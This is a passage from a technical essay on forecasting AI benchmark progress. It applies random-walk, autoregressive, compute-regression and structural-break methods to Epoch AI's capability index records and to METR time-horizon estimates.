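Estimating a trend line as well makes the bias worse, roughly −(2 + 4φ)/n. The ADF equation for the quarterly ECI values gives an estimate of 0.62 for φ. This is no evidence against a unit root, even though it would imply a strong pull back to the trend line if taken at face value. With 13 quarterly changes, the formula implies an average estimate of 0.54 when the true φ is 1, although the formula is only rough that close to a unit root.

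Dokuchaev and Hin (2018), in *On predictability of ultra short AR(1) sequences*, measured how much a poor estimate of φ worsens forecasts in even shorter series. They simulated autoregressions of four to six points in which φ changed once at an unknown time, and then forecast the next point. In the runs where φ was positive both before and after the change, forecasts using the fitted φ had a typical error 48% larger than forecasts using the true current φ with four points, 26% larger with five and 18% larger with six. These figures don't separate ordinary estimation error from the error caused by ignoring the break.

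Dokuchaev and Hin also tried a smoothing formula with weights fixed in advance. With four points, its error was 22% lower than the fitted autoregression's, but with six points the advantage nearly vanished. The formula did worse when φ was negative. Fixing φ at chosen values instead of estimating it applies the same idea to AI records.

### Evidence from older technologies

If one series isn't enough to choose between the two models, many series together might be. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly unit costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, and used the logarithm of cost, so a constant drift means a constant percentage fall each year.

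Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts from each possible past date, estimating the drift from the five latest yearly changes and forecasting up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated volatility of its own series so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as hard disks and beer. Many of the forecasts overlap in time, so they also simulated data sets of the same size and shape to see how much the pooled errors would vary by chance.

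The errors grew with the horizon h about as fast as h + h²/m predicts. On average, the random walk forecast better than a fitted trend line, especially at short horizons. However, the squared errors were about twice as large as independent innovations would produce. Farmer and Lafond matched them at nearly every horizon by adding a moving-average term with θ = 0.63, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next.

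They gave all 53 technologies the same value of θ because the series were too short to estimate it separately for each one. Leaving out eight implausible estimates, the individual values averaged only about 0.25. They did not resolve the difference between this average and the shared value. Some of the correlation may arise because many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year creates a correlation of up to 0.25 between neighbouring changes. AI records are not averages, so this part of the correlation would not apply to them.

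Using θ to adjust the forecasts reduced the errors by only a few percent. The correlation matters to a forecaster mainly because it widens the range. Doubling the variance makes the range about 1.4 times as wide.

Some of the 53 series contain breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but the breaks affected the errors they measured, so a range calibrated on those errors allows for breaks as large and as frequent as those in older technologies. The errors also fell as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the estimation window from 4 yearly changes to 16, as expected if drifts were stable.

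The test included only technologies whose costs showed a significant fall over their whole history. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which technologies would qualify, so real forecasts might have done somewhat worse. The test also covers unit costs, which can rise as well as fall, whereas a benchmark record can't go down.

### Uneven release dates

Farmer and Lafond had one observation per year, whereas AI records come at uneven intervals. A random walk adapts easily. If innovations accumulate at a steady rate, an increment over a gap of Δ years follows

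increment ~ Normal( μΔ, σ²Δ )

which means a normal distribution with mean μΔ and variance σ²Δ. The drift μ is in points per year. The volatility σ is in points per square root of a year, because it is the variance, not the standard deviation, that grows in proportion to time.

With n increments d₁ to dₙ over a total of T years, the estimates are

μ = (last score − first score) / T

σ² = (1/(n−1)) · Σ (dᵢ − μΔᵢ)² / Δᵢ

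and the standard error of μ is σ/√T. The forecast variance τ years ahead has the same two parts as before, with years in place of steps:

σ²τ( 1 + τ/T )

The number of records doesn't appear in the standard error of the drift. Doubling the number of releases within the same three years would improve the estimate of σ, but only data covering more years would improve the estimate of μ.

A trend-stationary model can handle uneven dates too. If φ is the correlation between deviations from the trend one year apart, the correlation across a gap of Δ years is φ^Δ. The forecaster must estimate φ along with the trend line, and that estimate is again biased in a small sample.

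### The record ECI as a random walk

The scores below are from Epoch AI's study of GPT-4's lead and are an earlier edition than the September scores used above. In this edition Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, just under GPT-5.5 Pro, so it does not set a record. The series therefore has 17 records and 16 increments. The "expected" column is μΔ, and the last column gives the surprise in standard deviations.

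| Release date | AI model | ECI | Increment | Expected | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.82 | | | |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.86 | 1.04 | 10.99 | −2.1 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.57 | 0.71 | 1.25 | −0.3 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.78 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.1 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 0.0 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.56 | 6.56 | 2.62 | 1.7 |
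| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.74 | 6.18 | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.92 | 2.18 | 3.06 | −0.4 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.10 | 2.18 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.04 | 0.94 | 1.72 | −0.4 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 0.1 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.48 | 0.48 | 1.90 | −0.7 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 2.95 | 1.31 | 1.0 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
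| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | 1.13 | 1.75 | −0.3 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | 2.06 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 3.38 | 1.53 | 1.1 |

The record rose by 35.47 points in 3.11 years, so the drift is 11.4 points a year. The volatility σ is 4.8 points per root year, or 4.6 if the forecaster divides by 16 instead of 15. The standard error of the drift is 2.7, which gives a 95% interval of 5.6 to 17.2 points a year. Halving the standard error would require about 12 years of data at the same volatility.

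Volatility is about 0.4 times the yearly drift. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the corresponding ratio is about 0.5 for transistors, 0.55 for hard disks and 0.8 for computer memory chips. The ECI record is therefore no noisier, relative to how fast it rises, than the costs of earlier computer hardware were relative to how fast they fell, though a capability index and a cost may not be comparable in this way.

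An ordinary straight line fitted to the same 17 records has a steeper slope, 13.4 points a year, and a standard error of only 0.9. The standard error is smaller because the fit treats the deviations from the line as independent. They clearly aren't, since GPT-4 lies 8.6 points above the line and the next five records all lie below it.

The two fits imply different 95% ranges around their central forecasts:

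| Time after the last record | Random walk with drift | Straight line, independent deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | ±5.3 points | ±7.5 points |
| 1 year | ±11.7 points | ±8.2 points |
| 2 years | ±18.5 points | ±9.3 points |

The random walk has a narrower range than the line three months ahead, because it starts from the latest record, whereas the line's forecast doesn't adjust for how far that record lies from the line. Two years ahead, the random walk's range is twice as wide as the line's, and uncertainty about the drift accounts for 39% of the random walk's variance.

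### Assumptions that the records violate

A record can never fall, so none of the 16 increments is negative. A normal distribution with these estimates would give about three negative increments on average, and the chance of it giving none is about 4%. The model describes short gaps especially poorly.

The model also treats the gaps between records as fixed in advance. But each gap lasts until a new record is set, so a series that ends at a record leaves out the time that has passed since then. Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro without beating its score. Counting those days lowers the drift from 11.4 to 11.0 points a year.

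The drift μ depends only on the first and last scores, so an error in GPT-4's score directly changes the trend. The 15 records in between affect only σ. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 121.4 to 133.4. With everything else unchanged, the lower figure would make the drift 12.8 points a year and the higher one 9.0.

Scores also change when Epoch AI re-estimates the index. In the edition with data to December 2025, o3-pro beat o3 by 1.99 points. The gap is 0.94 in the table above and 0.45 in the September scores, although both AI models had been out since June 2025. The overall fit changes less than the individual gaps. The September edition, which adds Claude Fable 5 as an 18th record, gives a drift of 11.2, a volatility of 5.3 and a standard error of 2.9. That standard error is smaller than the 3.5 from the carried-forward daily series because this formula spreads each jump over the time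 since the previous record.

It is harder to judge whether the surprises are independent. Neighbouring surprises in the table have a correlation of about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.25, so the data are compatible with both no correlation and the 0.45 that Farmer and Lafond needed. If 0.45 were right for AI records, the standard error of the drift would be about 3.7 instead of 2.7.

The most serious problem is the assumption that drift and volatility are constant. Three increments (the long wait after GPT-4, and the jumps to o1-mini and o1) account for 61% of the estimated variance. The wait alone takes up 31% of the period but contributed 3% of the rise. Without it, the drift would be 16.0 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the pace at about 8 points a year before the April 2024 speed-up and about 15 afterwards, though the first figure relies partly on very uncertain early scores. If the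 pace did change then, the estimated drift of 11.4 points a year is too high for the earlier period and too low for the later one.

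## Adding compute as an explanatory variable

A model with constant drift can't explain why the ECI began rising faster in 2024 or show whether the faster pace will last, but one that includes training compute might. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers plan for it years ahead, so a forecaster who knew how many ECI points a tenfold increase in compute adds could use those plans to forecast the index.

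There are several ways to add compute to an autoregression. In the equations below, x(t) is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so x rises by 1 when compute rises tenfold.

### Three equations

An ARX model puts compute next to the previous score:

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + b·x(t) + e(t)

Here b is only the effect in the first step. The higher score then raises the next one through φ·y(t−1), so a lasting rise of 1 in x eventually adds b/(1−φ) points. In *The ARIMAX model muddle* (R-bloggers, 2010), the statistician Rob Hyndman objects that this makes b hard to interpret, because it has meaning only in relation to the previous values of the series.

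He prefers a regression with ARIMA errors, in which the autoregression applies only to the part of the score that compute leaves unexplained:

y(t) = a + b·x(t) + n(t), with n(t) = φ·n(t−1) + e(t)

Now b is the whole effect of a tenfold increase in compute, and it arrives at once. A distributed-lag model spreads the effect over several steps by including past compute:

y(t) = a + b₀·x(t) + b₁·x(t−1) + b₂·x(t−2) + n(t)

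The total effect is b₀ + b₁ + b₂. The table shows how the score changes after compute rises tenfold and stays there. The coefficients are illustrative. The first three columns all end at 8 ECI points.

| Steps after the rise | ARX (b = 1.6, φ = 0.8) | ARIMA errors (b = 8) | Distributed lag (4, 3 and 1) | ARX (b = 1.6, φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 8 | 7 | 3.2 |
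| 2 | 3.9 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 8 | 8 | 17.6 |
| Limit | 8 | 8 | 8 | none |

A forecaster who took 1.6 as the total effect of compute would understate it by a factor of five. The total also depends heavily on φ, and estimates of φ from short series tend to be too low. With φ at 0.62, the estimate from the quarterly ECI, the same b would imply a total of 4.2 points instead of 8.

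The last column shows what goes wrong when an ARX model has a unit root. A single increase in compute then raises the drift forever, even if compute never grows again. The regression with ARIMA errors doesn't have this problem. If n(t) is a random walk with drift, the forecaster takes differences of both series, and the equation for unevenly spaced records becomes

increment = μΔ + b·(change in x) + innovation

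where Δ is the gap in years and the innovation has variance σ²Δ, as before. The drift μ now covers everything except compute, such as better algorithms and training data.

According to the R-bloggers post, the ARX model and the regression with ARIMA errors forecast about equally well, so the reason to prefer the regression is that its b is easier to interpret. That matters here because forecasters usually add compute to estimate what happens if its growth slows. A distributed-lag model makes sense when x measures a laboratory's total computing capacity, which may take months to affect a released AI model. But each lag adds a parameter, and compute at neighbouring dates is so similar that the separate coefficients are hard to estimate.

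### Trends that match by accident

Compute and the ECI have both risen steadily, and any two steadily rising series will fit each other well. *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, a Reed College econometrics chapter, regresses yearly attendance at American League baseball games on US income per person. Income accounts for 94% of the variation in attendance (R² = 0.939). When the same regression uses yearly changes in both series, R² drops to 0.005.

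Regression can indicate a relationship between unrelated series even when neither has a trend. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks with no drift, each 50 points long, and regressed one on the other. The usual test at the 5% level indicated a relationship in about three-quarters of 100 simulations. They calculated that the slope would have to be 11.2 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 2. With five unrelated explanatory series, the test indicated a relationship 96% of the time.

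The usual test fails because it treats the errors as independent. When y is a random walk and x is unrelated to it, the errors are also a random walk, so 50 observations contain far less information than 50 independent ones would. Short, persistent stationary series can cause the same problem. For two unrelated series of 20 points, each with φ = 0.9, Granger and Newbold give an expected R² of 0.47. A forecaster who found that compute accounted for half the variation in 20 ECI records would therefore have learned very little about whether the two are related.

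A low Durbin-Watson statistic is a warning sign. The statistic is about 2 when neighbouring residuals are uncorrelated and close to 0 when they are nearly the same. It averaged 0.32 in the simulations with one explanatory random walk. Granger and Newbold conclude that an equation with strongly autocorrelated residuals is misspecified, even if its R² is high.

Granger and Newbold advise differencing both series. With differenced random walks, the test gave false positives 8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When each random walk also contained independent noise, false positives after differencing were about twice as frequent as intended. ECI scores resemble this harder case because they contain measurement error on top of any random walk. Granger and Newbold didn't think differencing solved everything, and they suggest fitting the equation in both levels and changes and comparing the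 results.

### Cointegration

Differencing also discards information. Two series with unit roots can still move together in the long run, so that some combination y − βx is stationary even though neither series is. Statisticians then call them cointegrated, and a regression of their levels is no longer spurious. The forecaster can use the long-run relationship in an error-correction model, which the course notes *Time Series Regression with Trends* set out in a form like this:

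y(t) − y(t−1) = a − γ·( y(t−1) − β·x(t−1) ) + (past changes in y and x) + u(t)

The term in brackets measures how far the score was from the level implied by compute, up to a constant. If the record ECI was 2 points above that level and γ is 0.25, the next change will be half a point smaller than if there had been no gap.

In long series, least squares estimates β unusually well because its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, instead of 1/√n. But *Time Series Regression with Trends* warns that the estimate can be biased in small samples. To test for cointegration, the forecaster regresses y on x and tests the residuals for a unit root. With 17 observations and no trend term, the 5% cut-off is about −3.7, compared with −3.1 for an ordinary series, because least squares has already chosen the β that makes the residuals look most stationary. Like the unit-root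 tests on the ECI itself, this test has little power in such a short series and will usually miss a relationship even if one exists.

The ECI and compute may not be cointegrated. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier AI models gain about 0.3 units of capability, or about 7 ECI points, a year at a fixed amount of training compute. If this algorithmic progress is a random walk with drift, the gap between the ECI and the level implied by compute will wander without limit. The forecaster would then need a third series that measures algorithmic progress independently of the gap.

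### Compute and the calendar

Even if compute drives the scores, its effect is hard to separate from that of time. Frontier compute has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, so its logarithm rises almost linearly with time. When a regression includes both log compute and the date, either one can account for the same rise in scores.

In the differenced equation, the forecaster can estimate b only from periods when compute grew faster or slower than usual. An illustrative calculation shows how little this leaves. Suppose the forecaster has perfect compute data for the 17 ECI records in the earlier random-walk example, and compute strays from its trend with a volatility of 0.2 in x per root year. If the volatility of the ECI is still 4.8 points per root year, the standard error of b is

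4.8 / (0.2 × √15) ≈ 6.2 points

An estimate of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute would have a 95% interval from about −5 to 21. The interval is wider when compute grows more steadily.

One remedy is to include AI models that aren't at the frontier. Developers release small and large models in the same month, so a comparison between them varies compute while holding the date nearly constant. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind,

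C = k·log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the same in every year and b rises with time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses a related regression. It relates the logarithm of an AI model's benchmark error to the logarithm of its training compute, with separate constants for publication dates and developers. The constants absorb progress that the whole field shares and advantages that belong to one company. Compute was still the main source of improvement at the frontier, and a robustness test found no statistically significant change in its coefficient over time.

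These comparisons still assume that an algorithmic improvement helps small and large models equally, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions. Some improvements help much more at large scale, so part of what earlier studies measured as progress over time may have come from compute growth. Extrapolating from experiments, the paper suggests that two such improvements could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. If so, the drift μ in the differenced equation would itself shrink when compute growth slowed.

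### Laboratories choose their compute

An explanatory variable is strictly exogenous if its past, present and future values are all uncorrelated with the innovations. Rainfall is strictly exogenous in an equation for crop yields, since a good harvest doesn't change the weather. Compute is not strictly exogenous in a model of benchmark progress, because success on benchmarks attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for more compute.

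This feedback biases a simple regression of the ECI on compute. If the unexplained part n(t) is persistent, last year's upward surprise is still part of it this year and also affects this year's compute. Compute is then correlated with the error, so the least-squares estimate of its effect includes some of the old surprise. An ARX model reduces this bias by including the previous score. In a long series, this works as long as compute is predetermined, meaning that laboratories fixed it before the current innovation occurred. In a short series, some bias remains.

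Compute may not even be predetermined. A laboratory that finds a better training method in small experiments has a reason to use it in a larger run than usual. The resulting AI model scores well because of both the method and the compute, but the regression includes only the compute, so the estimate of b is too high. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) point out in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that economists have known about this problem in production data since the 1940s. Managers who learn that their firm has become more productive adjust its inputs, so a plain regression of output on inputs gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

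A biased estimate of b can still be useful for prediction, as long as laboratories keep choosing compute in the same way. It is less useful for predicting the effect of an export ban or an electricity shortage, because these would cut compute even though the outlook for algorithms had not worsened, a situation that the past data hardly cover.

### Missing compute figures

Public data don't contain enough compute figures for most of these methods. In a chosen sample of 62 AI systems, Costa found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

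| Systems in the sample | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Open-weight systems are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their developers tend to publish enough detail to calculate compute, but no open-weight system in the sample had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems in the sample, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

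Seven systems are enough to fit a line with one slope, but hardly anything more. Adding the release date to a regression of log horizon on log compute would raise the AICc penalty by 14, so the larger model would have a lower AICc only if the date eliminated more than about 86% of the squared error that compute left unexplained.

Whether a system has a compute figure depends on the company, the date and whether the system is open, all of which are also related to capability. Costa therefore treats the line through the seven systems as a description, which can't show whether the improvement came from compute, algorithms or something else. Dropping the systems without figures would remove the newest frontier systems from the analysis.

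Filling the gaps with estimates introduces random errors in x, which pull the estimate of b towards zero. Suppose the true b is 8 and each compute estimate has an independent error in x with a standard deviation of 0.2, a factor of about 1.6 in compute. If the true values of x have a standard deviation of 0.6 over the whole period, a regression in levels would give a b of about 7.2 on average. If the true changes in x between records have a standard deviation of 0.3, a regression in changes would give about 4.2. Differencing protects against spurious regression, but it removes much of the real variation in compute and keeps the errors.

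The forecaster also has to decide which compute to count. Reasoning models such as o1 use additional compute when they answer, which training compute figures leave out. If reasoning changed the relationship between training compute and scores, no single b fits the whole period. According to the Reed College chapter *Regression with Nonstationary Variables*, the usual fix is to split the sample where the relationship changed, but seven systems are too few to split.

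### A production function with a borrowed coefficient

One way around the shortage of data is to take the coefficient from somewhere else. Douglas and Verstyuk used a production function, an equation that economists use to relate a firm's output to its capital and labour:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is a measure of progress in AI. K is the total computing power installed in the US, calculated from investment, hardware prices and depreciation. L is the number of working computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is productivity. Taking logarithms makes the equation linear, with α as the coefficient on log K.

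They set α at 0.20 using payroll data instead of estimating it from the AI data. In a competitive industry with this production function, labour receives a share 1−α of value added, and payroll makes up about 80% of value added in US scientific research and development. Computing power doubled about every two years, so K^0.20 doubled about every ten, as did papers and patents on AI. For each output, they fitted only the average level of A.

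| Output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on AI | 26 | 0.88 |
| Patents on AI | 25 | 0.93 |
| Chess engine ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of many machine learning benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
| Image classification | 12 | 0.66 |
| Language modelling | 9 | 0.71 |

Douglas and Verstyuk fixed α in advance, which avoids the bias from managers' choices and removes the easiest way to get a spurious fit. All the series trend upwards, so these R² values would mean little if they had chosen α to fit the data. But even with α fixed, two unrelated series that happen to grow at compatible rates would give a high R². The errors are also clearly autocorrelated. Papers and patents were mostly above the predictions in the early decades and usually below them in the most recent one. Douglas and Verstyuk warn that a few decades of autocorrelated annual data are a small sample, which is why they kept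 the equation simple.

The equation does worst on the benchmark measures, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers and patents did over the full period. Douglas and Verstyuk think one reason may be that K covers all computing, while the share devoted to AI has grown. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. An α of 0.20 is a poor guide to how much a laboratory gains from a larger training run, because it describes the output of a whole research field and comes from data on a much broader industry.

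### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied a laboratory's compute more directly. They start by assuming that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rate of the horizon is then

horizon growth = γ · ( training compute growth + algorithmic growth )

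where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in training compute.

Next they assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which also need compute. In their equation for research, ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve, so algorithms can keep improving at a constant rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. After a transition of some months, algorithmic growth becomes proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a laboratory's research compute, the whole expression becomes

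horizon growth = constant · research compute growth

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. This result avoids the collinearity problem by assumption, so the forecaster doesn't have to separate compute from algorithms.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms within each family but different amounts of compute. They fitted one shared slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. Compute accounted for 90.6% of the variation left after the constants, and 94.9% after adjusting for some models' inefficient balance of size and training data. The estimated γ was about 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

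This design controls for date better than a time series does, because all the models in a family come from about the same date. But the evidence is thin, since it covers only two families and most of the horizons are estimated from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama horizons were measured directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than in METR's usual measurements. The slope also seems to flatten at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, and note that it can't distinguish their theory from others with a constant γ.

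The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news outlet The Information, and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability is forecast for 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the remaining progress happens before the slowdown. If γ falls as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

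Later measurements make the dates look too late. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. A one-month horizon is at most 3.4 doublings beyond that, which would take about two years even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. That points to 2028 at the latest, unless compute growth slows sooner than OpenAI planned. The theory also assumes a constant growth rate since 2019, which fits poorly with METR's finding that horizons have doubled faster since 2024.

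A more basic objection is that the main equation leaves out research labour, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers and found that halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. If AI systems did much of the research, effective labour could grow much faster, and a compute slowdown would reduce horizon growth less.

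### Forecasts that depend on a compute path

The dates from Whitfill and colleagues are conditional forecasts. They state what would happen if compute followed a particular path, and they can be correct even if OpenAI never follows it. An unconditional forecast has to predict compute too. In the differenced equation, the score h years after the last record is

y(T+h) = y(T) + μh + b·( x(T+h) − x(T) ) + innovations

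A conditional forecast uses the value of x(T+h) from the chosen path. In an unconditional forecast, x(T+h) is uncertain, which adds b² times its variance to the variance of the score.

Take an illustrative b of 8 ECI points per tenfold increase. If the forecast of x has a standard deviation of 0.3, a typical error means that compute turns out twice or half as large as expected. This contributes

8 × 0.3 = 2.4 points

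of standard deviation to the forecast of the ECI. Variances add, so if the conditional forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points, the unconditional one has √(5² + 2.4²), or about 5.5. That calculation treats errors in compute as unrelated to the innovations. If good results bring in money for more compute, the two will tend to be high together, and with a correlation of 0.5 the figure would be 6.5.

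The value of 8 is near the low end of what published estimates imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws on Epoch AI's work for an elasticity of about 6.5 ECI points per 2.72-fold increase in training compute, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. The horizon slope from Whitfill and colleagues, converted with the formula that links capability scores to METR's horizons, implies about 7 points per tenfold increase.

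This disagreement hardly affects a forecast in which compute keeps growing at its old pace. A larger b leaves less drift for μ to explain, and the total stays the same. It matters when compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, the ECI's drift of 11.4 points a year divides as follows:

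| Assumption | Points a year from compute | Points a year from other sources | Drift if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points per tenfold increase | 5.2 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 15 points per tenfold increase | 9.8 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| All progress depends on compute, as in the horizon theory | 11.4 | 0 | 5.7 |

After three years of slower growth in compute, the highest and lowest of these forecasts would differ by about 9 points, nearly half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 17 ECI records can't show which assumption is right, because they come from a period when compute was growing fast.

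## Testing for a break and dating it

The record ECI rose by an average of 11.4 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, but it hardly moved in the first of those years. If the drift changed in 2024, a forecaster should use the faster recent rate. If it didn't, the slow year and the fast ones are ordinary variation around 11.4. Statisticians call a lasting change in a model's parameters a structural break, and tests for a break differ mainly in how the forecaster chose the break date.

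### When the date is known in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The forecaster fits the model to the whole series, then fits it separately to the data before and after the suspected break. Two fits always leave smaller squared errors than one, so the test measures whether the reduction is larger than chance would produce:

F = ( (RSS₀ − RSS₁) / k ) / ( RSS₁ / (n − 2k) )

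RSS₀ is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, RSS₁ is the sum from the two separate fits, k is the number of parameters that may change, and n is the number of observations. When the record ECI is modeled as a random walk, only the drift may change, so k is 1. The observations are the 16 increments, so n is 16. Each squared error is divided by its gap in years, as in the earlier volatility estimate. If there was no break, F exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in a long series. With 16 increments, the 5% cut-off is 4.6.

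These cut-offs hold only if the break date is chosen without looking at the series. An obvious choice for AI is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. But the F statistic depends on which period includes o1-mini's jump of 6.6 points. If the new period includes it, the drift rises from 3.3 to 17.0 points a year and F is 9.8. If the old period includes it, the drift rises from 7.2 to 15.4 and F is 2.5, well short of significance.

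The first reading is more sensible because o1-mini was a reasoning model. But even when a forecaster has a good outside reason for the break date, the result depends on whether a single increment is placed before or after the break.

### When the forecaster searches for the date

Most people suspect a break because they have seen a bend in a chart. Running Chow's test at that bend produces too many false positives, because random variation also causes bends and people notice the sharpest one. Richard Quandt proposed computing the F statistic at every possible date and keeping the largest value. Donald Andrews worked out the cut-offs for that maximum in 1993.

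A forecaster who searched a long series with no break, using the old cut-off of 3.84, would wrongly find a break roughly a third of the time. Reducing false alarms to 5% requires a cut-off of about 8.7 for one changing parameter. The cut-off doesn't need to be higher because neighbouring dates split the data almost identically, so their F values are highly correlated and the search is equivalent to a handful of independent tests.

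The figure of 8.7 assumes that the search excludes the first and last 15% of the observations, because a break near either end leaves one segment with so little data that its estimated drift is almost meaningless. In a series of 17 records, 15% is 2.55, so the shortest segment allowed still has only two or three points, depending on rounding, and the trimming rule hardly helps.

The table applies the search to the same 17 records as the random-walk example. Each break comes immediately after the record named.

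| Break after | Increments before | Drift before (points a year) | Drift after (points a year) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 29 Feb 2024 | 1 | 1.1 | 16.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 9 Apr 2024 | 2 | 1.6 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 3 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun 2024 | 4 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 9.8 |
| o1-mini, 12 Sep 2024 | 5 | 7.2 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 6 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 0.6 |

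No later date gives an F above 2.3. The maximum is 11.8, on 9 April 2024, which exceeds Andrews's cut-off of 8.7. That cut-off is for long series, though. Raising it in the same proportion as the ordinary cut-off (from 3.84 to 4.6) gives about 10.4, a rough adjustment that is probably more accurate for 16 increments. The maximum still exceeds this. If the forecaster rounds the trimming up to three increments, that rules out 9 April and leaves 13 May as the best date, with an F of 10.5, which barely passes.

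The F values also don't give a precise date for the break, because they are nearly level from February to June 2024. Before that, GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. The series has no observations during that time, so it can't be used to test for a break in the summer or autumn of 2023.

### What happens without the first year

The test's evidence for a break comes entirely from one increment, which covers the 352-day gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Only one other increment comes before 9 April 2024. Starting the series at Claude 3 Opus removes the long increment and keeps the other 15. The F statistic at 9 April then falls from 11.8 to 0.7, and no date in the shorter series gives more than 1.7.

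Whether the year-long gap after GPT-4 belongs in the series depends on whether GPT-4 was a one-off jump or on the trend. If it was a one-off jump, the gap isn't evidence of a slower drift. The series would then start unusually high, which would make progress look slow at first and faster later. If GPT-4 was on the trend, progress did stall for a year. We can't tell which is true from records that begin with GPT-4.

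Two other checks weaken the result. Epoch AI's September edition of the scores, which adds Claude Fable 5 as an 18th record, gives an F of 8.2 for 9 April, just under Andrews's cut-off. The calculation also assumes that the surprises are independent. If neighbouring surprises had the correlation of 0.45 that Farmer and Lafond found in older technologies, the drift estimates would have nearly twice the variance, and the F of 11.8 would fall to about 6.

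### More than one break

Progress may have changed pace several times. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method finds the best placement of any given number of breaks. The forecaster sets a minimum segment length, computes the squared error for every permitted segment, and uses an algorithm to find the combination with the smallest total error. To choose the number of breaks, the forecaster tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break doesn't reduce the error enough. The cut-off for adding a break rises at each stage because each stage is a new search.

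If each segment must have at least three increments, the best pair of breaks in the ECI records is 13 May and 17 December 2024. The drift is 2.5 points a year up to May, 23.4 from May to December, and 13.8 afterwards. On this account, progress sped up sharply in 2024, when developers first trained models to reason, then slowed to a pace not far above the long-run average.

That history is plausible, and whether the current drift is 13.8 or 16.6 matters for a forecast. But adding the second break gives an F statistic of only 3.2, below the cut-off of about 10 at that stage. The fast segment has three increments. Bai and Perron's method would stop at one break, mainly because 16 increments provide little evidence.

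### Breaks that look like unit roots
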